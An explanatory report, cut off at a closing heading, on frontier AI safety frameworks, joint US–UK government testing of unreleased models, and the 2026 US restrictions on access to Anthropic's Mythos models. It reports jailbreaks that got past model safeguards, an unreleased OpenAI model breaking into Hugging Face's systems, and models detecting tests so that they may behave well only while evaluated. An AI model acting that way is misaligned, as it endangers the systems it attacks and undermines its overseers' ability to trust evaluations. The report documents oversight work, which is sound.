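OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a "High" and a "Critical" threshold in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a broad goal. OpenAI will not release a High model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. If a model reaches Critical, the company has to "halt further development" until it has specified good enough safeguards.

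On paper, this is close to what OpenAI promised in Seoul. But the company's leadership can reject the advice of its internal safety group. When OpenAI announced the 2025 version in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, it also said it may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

OpenAI had to apply the rule in August 2026. Astra, a model it had not yet released, did so well in tests that the company could not rule out that it had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, as OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused the internal work on Astra that did not meet new, stricter security controls, but let other work continue. Eleven days later, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company had paused one kind of training for two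 weeks, was keeping its largest planned run of that kind on hold, and had begun to rewrite the framework.

This fell short of halting development. OpenAI could argue that it had only failed to rule out the Critical level and that the new controls were the safeguards its rule required, though it made both judgments itself.

Even so, OpenAI stopped some valuable work because of a threshold it had written down in advance, and that is the best evidence so far that the method agreed in Seoul can change what a developer does. The evidence is imperfect because in July another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and that alone might have caused a pause. (OpenAI said the new measures were not simply a reaction to the break-in.) The framework also dates from before the summit, so the summit deserves at most part of the credit.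 The caution continued after the summer. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, OpenAI named GPT-6.1 Astra as a model it had held back to meet its safety standards.

Anthropic has changed its promise more openly. Its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, still defines thresholds. One is crossed when a model could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. Another is crossed when a model could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost. For each threshold, Anthropic describes what it will do itself and, separately, what it thinks the whole industry should do. It no longer commits itself to the industry recommendations.

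Until February 2026, Anthropic was committed to not training or deploying a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. It now promises to delay a highly capable model if it has either clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or strong evidence that all competitors that have one can make a strong case that they have contained the risk. In the second case, Anthropic must match those competitors. In other cases, it "would strongly consider pausing".

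Anthropic keeps its Seoul promises to define risk thresholds and to explain changes publicly, which it does in a published log. It no longer promises unconditionally not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it can't keep below those thresholds. It now also publishes regular risk reports, has outside experts review some of them, and lets those experts publish their disagreements.

GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, judged in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that it was better for the company to be honest about its constraints than to keep a commitment it would not follow in practice. It also feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. The Future of Life Institute's index recommends that Anthropic reverse the change. GovAI has the stronger argument if Anthropic would have broken the old promise under pressure, but nobody can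 know whether it would have, because Anthropic says the situation it was worried about had not yet arisen.

### The New Delhi commitments

The companies that made promises in New Delhi have until the Geneva summit in June 2027 to publish their findings on how people use AI, so it is too early to call that promise broken. No published study appears to have scored the companies on either New Delhi promise yet.

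The promise on usage data will be a poor test of whether the summit changed what companies do, because Anthropic and OpenAI were already publishing studies of how people use their models in 2025, before the summit. The promise to test models in more languages would be more informative, but it doesn't specify how many languages or how well a model must perform, so a company could report progress after running a single new test in Hindi.

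### The International AI Safety Report

At Bletchley, governments promised to build a shared understanding of the risks. The main result is the International AI Safety Report, which surveys research on what general-purpose AI can do, what could go wrong and how well safeguards work. Governments agreed to support the Turing Award-winning computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as its leader, and an interim version came out in May 2024, as Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reports. The full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026, each shortly before a summit.

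About a hundred independent experts contribute to each edition, and AISI provides the secretariat. Each participating country nominates a member to an advisory panel that comments on drafts, but Bengio and the writers decide what goes in. In the UN's climate panel, by contrast, governments approve the summary line by line. Because governments can back the AI report without agreeing to every sentence, they can join more easily, but they can also ignore the report more easily.

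The 2025 edition divided the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and wider effects on society. It found broad agreement that the systems of the time could not escape human control, but wide disagreement about whether later ones would. It also described an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which may waste effort if they act on thin evidence but may be too late if they wait for proof.

A year later the evidence was firmer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reported that several developers had added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. It also reported that models had become better at telling a test from real use. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, an institute's pre-release results may reveal little about how it will behave after release. Most risk management was still voluntary.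 The report cited METR's comparison and SaferAI's scores, so the evidence on company promises was available to governments before they met in New Delhi.

All four governments had members on the panel for the 2025 edition. Britain, Japan and India also backed the 2026 edition, but the United States did not. Bengio confirmed to TIME that the American government had commented on earlier drafts but declined to support the final text.

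The promise therefore led to a substantive report, which has continued even though the United States stopped supporting it after the change of government in Washington. There is much less evidence that the report has influenced policy. Two weeks after the 2026 edition came out, governments at the New Delhi summit endorsed a declaration that did not contain the word "risk".

### Competition and the law

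Anthropic justified its rewrite with an old objection to voluntary promises, that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful set the pace and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier. OpenAI made a related complaint at the end of November 2026, when it called for common limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI said it had lost ground by pausing and had to make such choices without knowing whether other companies applied comparable standards.

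Both companies have an interest in this argument, because it excuses them from acting alone. But OpenAI paused anyway, and Anthropic delayed the training of new advanced models by six weeks, so competition has not ruled out restraint for weeks at a time. Anthropic has in effect said that it might not hold back for a year while a rival overtook it.

Conditional promises also carry a danger. Stelling and colleagues warn that if every company measures its risks against those of its competitors, the whole industry can lower its standards without any company breaking its word.

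The usual reply, that voluntary promises gave lawmakers something to copy, is largely true. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by one of the people who worked on the idea of such policies with METR in 2023, describes the original aim as forcing developers to work urgently on safeguards. Two sets of rules have since used this method.

- **California's Senate Bill 53** requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. In it they must describe how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. A company that violates its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, though it is unclear what would count as one.
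- **The EU's Code of Practice** asks companies to define measurable tiers of risk for each serious danger, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It also asks them to go ahead with a model only if they find the risks acceptable, which is close to the stopping rule from Seoul. The Code is optional, but the duties in the EU's AI Act behind it are not, and the European Commission has had powers to enforce them since August 2026, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains.

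OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to explain how it complies with both sets of rules, shows this descent by crediting METR's original proposal. But the law was modelled on the companies' frameworks, and the first of these came before the Seoul summit. The summit turned the practice of a few companies into an expectation for twenty.

California's law also leaves the most important choice to developers, who still set their own thresholds. Since the state can fine a company for breaking its own framework, a cautious lawyer would presumably advise writing a vague one. Anthropic and OpenAI now keep separate documents for legal compliance, so a promise that appears only in their voluntary policies may have no legal force.

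California passed one set of rules and the EU the other. None of the four national governments has written the Seoul promises into law, and a British, Japanese or Indian official who thinks an American company has broken its framework can complain to the company but cannot fine it.

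## How do the British and American institutes test models together?

A government can test a company's models and tell the company what is wrong with them, even if it cannot fine the company for breaking the company's own framework. The American and British institutes began doing this together in 2024, when they tested two unreleased models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, and published the results. They have published at least one joint assessment since, but it covers a Chinese model.

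### The memorandum of April 2024

US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and British Technology Secretary Michelle Donelan signed a memorandum of understanding on 1 April 2024. It took effect immediately, according to the US Department of Commerce. The UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024) summarises what the two institutes intended to do:

- develop a shared approach to evaluations, including methods, infrastructure and processes
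- carry out at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model
- collaborate on technical research
- explore exchanges of staff
- share information "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts"

Only the joint test is specific enough for an outsider to check, and no developer had to agree to it because it was to use a model open to the public. A promise to explore staff exchanges commits neither side to sending anyone. The reference to contracts could greatly restrict what the institutes share. A developer that gives an institute early access will usually want its secrets kept, and if its contract with AISI forbids passing on results, the memorandum does not entitle the Americans to see them.

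The institutes needed the companies to give them access to unreleased models. AISI tested the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it in June 2024, and shared the results with the American institute. In August the American institute announced its own agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Once both institutes had access to the same unreleased model, they could test it together.

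### A joint test, step by step

The two tests in 2024 followed nearly the same procedure. The institutes described it in their report on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

1. The developer gives both institutes access to the model for a limited period before release. The version they get may differ from the final product.
2. The institutes choose the areas of risk. For Claude these were biology, cybersecurity, software and AI development, and safeguards. For OpenAI's o1 they left out safeguards.
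3. They divide the work. Each institute runs its own tests, and the two discuss methods and what the results mean.
4. Staff try the tests on a separate set of practice tasks, read through what the model did, and fix whatever held it back, such as a confusing instruction or a faulty tool.
5. They run the full set of tests, usually several times per task, and score the results, mostly by computer.
6. They run the same tests on earlier models and, where they have the data, compare the scores with those of people.
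7. They give their initial findings to the developer before release.
8. They publish a report after release. The one on Claude came out four weeks after the model.

MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) put "joint" in quotation marks because the institutes had run "separate but complementary tests". That description is fair, because they shared a model and a report but mostly ran their own tests.

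The practice runs are necessary because a model can fail a test due to faults in the testing software. A language model only produces text, so testers connect it to a simple program that lets it act. The program sends the model the task, a list of tools and a record of everything so far. The model replies with a command. The program runs the command on an isolated virtual computer, adds the output to the record and sends the updated record back to the model. This repeats until the model succeeds or reaches a limit, which was 100 messages in the American cyber tests. If the program misreads the commands, even a capable model will score zero. AISI was still finding faults of this kind after its full run on Claude, and scores rose when it fixed two of them.

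Testers also have only a short period before release, while the public will have months to learn how to get the most out of a model. A low score may only mean that the testers ran out of time.

### What the two tests found

Both models are long out of date, so their scores are now mainly useful as a record of the method. The o1 figures come from a second report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024), published that December. The cyber scores are the share of tasks a model solved at least once in ten attempts. The other scores are averages over all attempts.

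| Test | Run by | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber, "technical non-expert" tasks | Britain | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| Cyber, "apprentice" tasks | Britain | 36% | 29% | 46% or 36% | 46% |
| Cyber, 40 competition tasks | US | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Improving AI models | US | 57% | 48% or 46% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering | Britain | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
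| Machine learning | Britain | 5% | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| General reasoning | Britain | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

(Where a cell has two figures, the institutes gave one in their summary and another in their detailed results.)

The cyber tasks were *capture-the-flag* challenges, in which the model must break into a practice system and find a hidden string of characters. The American institute used Cybench, a public set of challenges from four competitions. AISI used 47 challenges. Experts had written 32 of them privately, which reduced the risk that a model had seen the answers in training.

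In the American test of AI development, the model had to improve another AI model, such as one that recognises sea creatures in underwater photographs. A score of 0% meant no improvement, and 100% meant matching the best human entry. The British software tasks included repairing broken servers and debugging small programs.

Claude was slightly better than its predecessor at most of the cyber tasks, but the difference was often within the margin of error. AISI staff also worked alongside the model to see how much help it needed. In one task, they gave Claude the right strategy for exploiting a website's cookies and an outline of the code, but it still could not write a working attack.

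For biology, the American institute gave Claude multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory work and compared its results with those of PhD-level experts. Claude did worse than the experts at planning DNA cloning, troubleshooting lab protocols and reading figures. It did about as well at reading tables, and slightly better at questions on DNA and protein sequences when it had software tools. The British institute chose not to publish its own biology findings.

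The results on safeguards were the most worrying. AISI tested the new version of Claude with a *jailbreak*, a prompt designed to get past a model's safeguards, that it had developed against the previous version and left unchanged. With it, Claude complied with a public set of harmful requests 78% of the time, and with 98% of the requests at least once in five attempts. The American institute tried this jailbreak and three others. With each, at least half of Claude's answers scored four or five out of five for helpfulness. Without a jailbreak, 98% got the lowest score.

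AISI concluded that Anthropic's safeguards "would not reliably prevent determined actors" from getting harmful answers. The institutes added that earlier research had found similar weaknesses in other public models.

OpenAI had trained o1 to reason at length before answering. The model solved every Cybench task that any of the comparison models solved, plus three more, all in cryptography. Specialists from the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, read records of its attempts and commented on how realistic the tasks were.

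In biology, o1 fell short of the human experts on most question sets, but it matched them on the cloning questions when the testers had it answer each question twenty times and took its most common answer. When the American institute rewrote some of the sequence questions without multiple-choice options, o1's scores mostly dropped. Many of its wrong answers were off by one, such as 380 instead of 379, which earns no credit under strict marking.

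The version of o1 that the institutes received had trouble using tools and formatting its output, so staff adapted their software and reran the full tests. o1 still scored only 24% on a British task with deliberately faulty tools, against 73% for o1-preview, an earlier and supposedly weaker model. It's hard to tell how much of that gap came from the model's reasoning and how much from the version being unfinished. AISI said it had too little time to estimate the upper limit of o1's abilities.

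In both reports the institutes warned readers not to treat the results as a sign that a model was safe or fit for release. AISI's cyber tasks went up to the level of an experienced expert but not a state-backed team, and its automated tests did not cover social engineering (tricking people into giving access). The American biology questions measured general laboratory skill and left out knowledge of biological weapons. The institutes recommended uplift studies, which they had not run, to find out whether a model helps people in a real laboratory.

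### How much one score can tell

Claude solved five of the 14 "apprentice" cyber tasks, or 36%, at least once in ten attempts. Tasks at this level require the skills of someone with one to three years' professional experience in cybersecurity. The previous version of Claude solved four, so the gap of seven percentage points between the two models is a single task.

The institutes reported their scores with a *standard error*, an estimate of how far a score would typically move if they had picked a different set of similar tasks. Five successes out of 14 is a score of 36%, with a standard error of √(0.36 × 0.64 / 14), or about 13 percentage points. Another set of similar tasks could easily have produced a score of 25% or 45%.

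A month later, when AISI used Claude as a comparison for o1, the same version scored 46%, this time on 13 tasks. The report also gives two scores for o1 on these tasks, 36% and 46%, which looks like a mistake. The higher score is more likely to be right, since six out of 13 is 46% and no whole number of tasks gives 36%.

Counting one success in ten as a pass makes sense in cybersecurity because attackers can usually see whether an attack worked and try again. It would make less sense if a failed attempt alerted the victim, which this kind of practice system doesn't simulate. The score therefore shows that Claude could solve some puzzles that would challenge a beginner in the profession, but not that it was better than its predecessor or could have broken into a real company.

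### The partnership under the Trump administration

Testing continued after the American institute became CAISI in June 2025. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI and Anthropic that September described about a year of work with both institutes, whose researchers had found previously unknown vulnerabilities in the companies' models and ways to attack them.

The same month, the two governments signed the Technology Prosperity Deal, another non-binding memorandum, which covered AI, nuclear energy and quantum computing. Under it, the institutes were to work on best practice in measurement and standards, improve understanding of the most advanced models, and exchange staff. The US government suspended the deal in December 2025 because of disagreements over wider trade terms. Testing didn't depend on the deal, and the institutes kept working together.

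In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and disclosed that it had renegotiated its earlier ones with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit the new administration's priorities. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models. Most of these evaluations have no public report.

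Two features of the new agreements affect any joint work with Britain. First, developers now frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, so testers can measure what a model can do without first having to bypass its safeguards. This kind of access was contentious in 2024. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, inferred from Anthropic's silence that AISI had only shallow access to the June model, and warned that testers with such access may miss dangerous abilities that users with more time would find later.

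Second, the agreements allow CAISI to test in classified environments. This is sensible for work on weapons, but may make results harder to share, even with a close ally. CEPA's *Britain sets AI safety standards* observes that governments do not want to depend on classified American assessments any more than on a company's own claims.

Britain has kept its own links with the developers. Microsoft reached an agreement with AISI alongside its agreement with CAISI, according to IT Pro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*. The American agreement concerns better methods for provoking misuse and unexpected behaviour. The British one covers dangerous capabilities, safeguards and how chatbots treat users in sensitive situations, the last of which is outside CAISI's narrower brief.

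When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access for safety testing. It published its findings six days later, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). (In September the White House reportedly wanted American testers to go first, as Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, described, but AISI was testing the latest models again by October.)

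In mid-2026 the institutes published together again, releasing a preliminary assessment of the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to the AI Security Institute's summary, Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models. The institutes do not appear to have published another joint report on an unreleased American model since the one on o1. Their joint reports have therefore moved from American models to a Chinese competitor's, which suits CAISI's mandate to assess foreign models. Reporting on a Chinese model is also easier, because it doesn't put an American developer's secrets at risk.

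Joint work on American models may well continue in private. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) still lists the American centre, under its newest name, as a partner in testing and research.

### What Britain agreed with Canada

On 13 October 2026 Britain and Canada renewed their May 2024 partnership on AI safety. The British Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) covers security standards, information sharing, and technical cooperation between the two countries' institutes.

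Britain and Canada's terms for sharing information are more practical than those in the 2024 US-UK memorandum, which provided only for the institutes to share information within the limits of laws and contracts. The two countries plan regular exchanges on frontier capabilities, new risks and evaluation methods. They will send sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance that also includes the United States, Australia and New Zealand. This gives officials an existing secure channel for findings too dangerous to publish.

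The Canadian agreement is weaker on testing. The two governments will "explore" coordinated evaluations and staff exchanges, whereas the American and British institutes said they intended to run one joint test. In 2024, those institutes were just as tentative about staff exchanges.

### What a joint test adds

Two institutes can run more tests than one in the short time before a release. Each can also draw on its own government's specialists. The NSA and CISA helped with the o1 tests, and Britain's interior ministry helped AISI write criminal requests that Claude should refuse. The institutes can also correct for each other's weaknesses. The Americans relied heavily on public tasks, which may have been in a model's training data, and AISI's private tasks partly checked for this. Claude did slightly worse on the private tasks, but there were too few to draw a firm conclusion.

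The best example of real joint work is the test of a jailbreak that the British institute shared with the American one. Each institute used it on the new Claude and graded the answers by its own method, and both found that it worked. This is close to replication, the standard way to check that a result doesn't depend on one team's choices.

Elsewhere the institutes used different tests, which makes their disagreements hard to interpret. On the American cyber tasks o1 scored 45% and Claude 35%, but on AISI's "non-expert" tasks o1 scored 79% and Claude 90%. Perhaps o1 was better at competition puzzles, many of which involve cryptography, or perhaps one institute's software suited it better. Chance could also explain much of the difference. If both institutes had run even a dozen identical tasks, they could have narrowed down the explanations. The wider network of institutes has since tried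 using the same tasks to test other models.

There is no public evidence that either joint test in 2024 delayed or changed a release. Before Claude's launch, the institutes gave Anthropic at least their initial findings, and may have told it that known jailbreaks worked on the model. Anthropic still released it on 22 October. The release was defensible because models of that generation did worse than experts at most of the dangerous tasks, and rival products had the same weakness to jailbreaks.

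Later work by the institutes did change products. OpenAI said in September 2025 that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a user's behalf, and that the company had fixed them within one business day. OpenAI had already released the product when the flaws were found. Anthropic said that a jailbreak found by government testers had led it to restructure part of its safeguards. Both companies gain from appearing responsive, but their claims are specific, and their engineers might not have found the flaws without outside help.

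Mythos is the only model that a developer has withheld from the public around the time of a government test. Anthropic withheld it because it feared the model could find and exploit flaws in networks around the world, and announced the decision six days before AISI published its findings. AISI may have shared some findings privately beforehand, but nothing public suggests that they were decisive.

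## What happened when the United States restricted foreign access to its models in 2026?

In June 2026 the US government barred all foreigners from two Anthropic models for 18 days. In September it asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from Britain's AISI until American officials had examined them, and it dropped the request in October after British lobbying. The US government can reimpose either restriction, and no ally is known to hold a written guarantee of access.

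The evidence is better for June than for September. The White House published its executive order, and Anthropic quoted the directive it received. The main sources for the September request and its withdrawal are journalists and British officials.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and limits who can use it | Company statements |
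| 2 June | Trump signs an order on early government access to models; Anthropic gives more foreign organisations access to Mythos | Official text; company announcement |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreigners from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Letter quoted by Anthropic |
| 26 June | The department lets selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again | Press reports |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls | Commerce secretary's public post; letter seen by Reuters |
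| 1 September | Anthropic releases Mythos 5.1 to American organisations only | Letter from AISI's director |
| 24 September | Politico reports the White House request to hold models back from AISI | Press reports, confirmed by a British official |
| 11–12 October | The US government drops the request | Press report, then a British minister's speech |

### Who got Mythos first

In April, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, the first model of its series, from the public. According to *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released* (Forrest, 2026), the company said that the model had found vulnerabilities in all operating systems and all browsers in its tests. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to a limited group of organisations so that they could repair their own systems before attackers had a comparable tool.

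The company itself chose this first restriction, which favoured the organisations that run American infrastructure. But a bank in Tokyo uses much the same operating systems as a bank in New York. If the Tokyo bank could not use Mythos, it had to wait for somebody else to find and fix the flaws in those systems.

Anthropic widened the group on 2 June and by 9 June had given access to about 150 more organisations in 15 countries. Japan's government and banks gained access on 2 June, after talks with the US Treasury. India's government is not known to have gained access to any restricted version of Mythos.

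The Treasury made sense as a channel for Japan because banks are an obvious target for cyberattacks, and because an executive order Trump signed the same day gave the department a leading role in deciding how the government would handle such models.

### The executive order of 2 June

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave officials 60 days to set up a voluntary procedure for early access:

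1. Agencies develop a classified test of what models can do in cyberattacks, and set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are above it. These are "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is still working on qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
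4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public release. Suppose a developer has a model ready for outside testing six weeks before launch. If the American government takes its full 30 days, everybody else has 12 days left. A British team that had planned six weeks of tests would have to drop most of them or ask the developer to postpone the launch.

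The order does not mention allied governments. It allows officials to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but a foreign institute has no right to see them and cannot check the threshold, which is classified. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, contrasts this with the EU, whose AI Office can also demand access to models but does so under published law.

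Developers can refuse to take part, but Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden warned in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) that companies that did so might be less likely to win government contracts or places as trusted partners. They also saw continuity with the Biden administration, which in 2023 had secured voluntary promises of testing before release. The main change was the focus on cybersecurity and national security.

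### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released two successors to the preview on 9 June: Mythos 5, for approved organisations, and Fable 5, a version of Mythos for the public with extra safeguards. When a user's request went beyond set limits, the system passed it to an older, weaker model. A British minister told the House of Lords that AISI had examined both models before release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

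Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend access to both models for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including the company's own foreign employees. He relied on export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to other countries. Under American rules, giving such technology to a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export.

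The order was aimed at foreigners, but Anthropic could not readily tell which of its users were foreign. It therefore switched off both models for everyone, including American hospitals and software companies.

Lutnick did not explain the security concern in detail. Gold (2026) reported in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced* that a partner had told the government about a jailbreak that allegedly gave Fable the abilities of Mythos, and that CNN had learned the partner was Amazon.

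Anthropic disputed how serious the reported jailbreak was. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) distinguished a universal jailbreak, which gets past a model's safeguards across a wide range of requests, from a narrow one that works only in particular circumstances. Testers, including the US government and AISI, had spent thousands of hours on Fable without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic said the reported one amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without any jailbreak. Anthropic argued that if the government recalled every model with a weakness of this kind, no developer could release a new one.

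Anthropic had every reason to play the problem down, but some outside experts supported it. In an open letter covered in iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*, prominent security specialists asked the Commerce Department to lift the controls. They accepted that models of this class could find vulnerabilities and write working attacks, but argued that they already used other models for similar work every day, so the ban mostly hurt defenders. The government has not published evidence that would settle the matter.

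Even if the government was right about the jailbreak, restricting access by nationality was an odd response, because a jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one. As written, the directive would have left Fable available to American users without fixing its weakness, while cutting off the British specialists who had helped test its safeguards.

On 26 June the department let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic had added safeguards against the technique Amazon had found. Fable 5 was available worldwide again from 1 July.

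Anthropic accepted conditions in return. According to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026), Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards and releases for "Mythos, Fable, and future models". Cyber Security News (2026) reported that the department reserved the right to require licences again if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed. Trump's order had ruled out compulsory licensing less than a month before, but Anthropic now had to plan its releases knowing that the department could impose it.

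Anthropic and the administration were already on bad terms. The company had clashed with the Pentagon over the use of its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the government had designated it a supply-chain risk. RUSI saw the directive partly as a public display of what the government could do to a developer. That is plausible, but the White House also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. OpenAI complied and said such a process should not become the long-term default. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he did not mind extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

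### The trusted partners scheme

Shortly after the directive, governments at the G7 summit in Evian, France, discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to restricted American models. The executive order had used the same phrase for organisations that get a model before the public does. The scheme appealed to the allies because a standing arrangement would spare them from negotiating over each model separately.

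The scheme does not appear to have come into being. RUSI found that a meeting in Evian between Trump, European leaders and the heads of AI companies had produced nothing conclusive and had not dealt with the directive. The White House and Anthropic were working on a way to rate the severity of flaws in models, but allies had no role in that work. On 26 June the Commerce Department reopened Mythos 5 to domestic organisations. In September Britain, the ally with the closest testing relationship, was denied access to a new model, along with everyone else abroad.

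### The halt on American publications

CAISI also stopped publishing evaluations, reportedly because officials ordered it to, so allies had fewer to read. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 came out in mid-2026, so the halt either began later or had exceptions.

There is no sign that the government has ended the halt, which makes American reviews less useful to other countries. If CAISI published its results or sent them to its partners, a British official waiting for access would at least know what the Americans had found. Officials may share results privately, but the public record does not show whether they do.

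### Britain loses access and regains it

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September to approved American organisations. The company left AISI out of pre-release testing for the first time, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The EU's cybersecurity agency also had no access, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

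Some British officials suspected that the US government had asked Anthropic to deny Britain access to its new model, according to a Financial Times report retold in Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*. Anthropic declined to comment. The week before, it had said it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad.

AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed the exclusion in a letter to a parliamentary committee that month. Anthropic had told the institute that nobody outside the United States had the model. Although AISI lacked this model, de Zoete pointed out that it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, and wrote that its "trusted relationships" still let it test models that represented "industry-wide capability jumps".

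MPs had been finding it hard to question the institute in person. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained to de Zoete on 7 September that AISI had taken almost two months to respond to a request for a meeting, and had then offered a date when members were away. (The committee wanted evidence for an inquiry into AI and work.)

The problem soon affected models other than Mythos. On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share their new models with AISI until American authorities had tested them. A senior US official explained to Politico, in remarks quoted by Mint, that "they're American companies and this has been our policy with every new frontier model".

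A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose story Business Standard published as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. OpenAI declined to comment, and Anthropic and the White House did not immediately respond. British ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely.

If the US official was right that the policy applied to every new frontier model, it may also explain the exclusion from Mythos 5.1. AISI's early test of GPT-6 Astra could still be consistent with the policy, since the Americans could have finished reviewing that model first. But nobody has published a policy, so British officials could not look up which models it covered or how long a review should take.

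The companies could in principle have refused the White House's request, but Anthropic was in a poor position to do so. It had promised in June to work with the government on future releases, and the Commerce Department had kept the option of reimposing export controls on the company. OpenAI is not known to have been subject to such a letter, but it had seen what happened to Anthropic.

The timing was awkward for Prime Minister Andy Burnham, who was due to meet Trump in New York on the day the new models came out. Burnham was there promoting AISI as a leading body for AI safety and Britain as an "honest broker" between countries. He called for a single set of global principles and standards. Trump dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme".

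The request lasted less than three weeks after it became public. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its position and that developers could again give AISI models before release (cited in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced the next day that AISI was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not name all the models or say whether Mythos 5.1 was among them.

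Narayan had lobbied for the change himself, the Telegraph wrote. In his speech he credited a recent summit of ministers and technology executives with King Charles III, according to NDTV Profit. The administration may also have grown more interested in safety for its own reasons, since its new AI task force had said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models. No American document setting out Britain's access has appeared.

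### What AISI has tested since

The strongest evidence that the reversal restored access is AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published on 2 December 2026. It draws on the institute's pre-deployment testing, which included a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic had excluded AISI from the Mythos series three months earlier.

A day earlier, AISI had published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). In the tests, the models had to find their own way into a realistic company network with no deliberately planted weaknesses. AISI ran the tests with the models' cyber safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers cannot do, so OpenAI must have cooperated considerably.

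Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland also ended a letter to Byrne on 4 December by saying that the company looked forward to continuing its work with AISI. In the same letter, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) declined to give the committee an uncensored copy of METR's report on how far AI is speeding up the company's own research, because the omitted passages were commercially sensitive. British MPs, like British testers, depend on what an American developer is willing to show them.

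### Should American officials go first?

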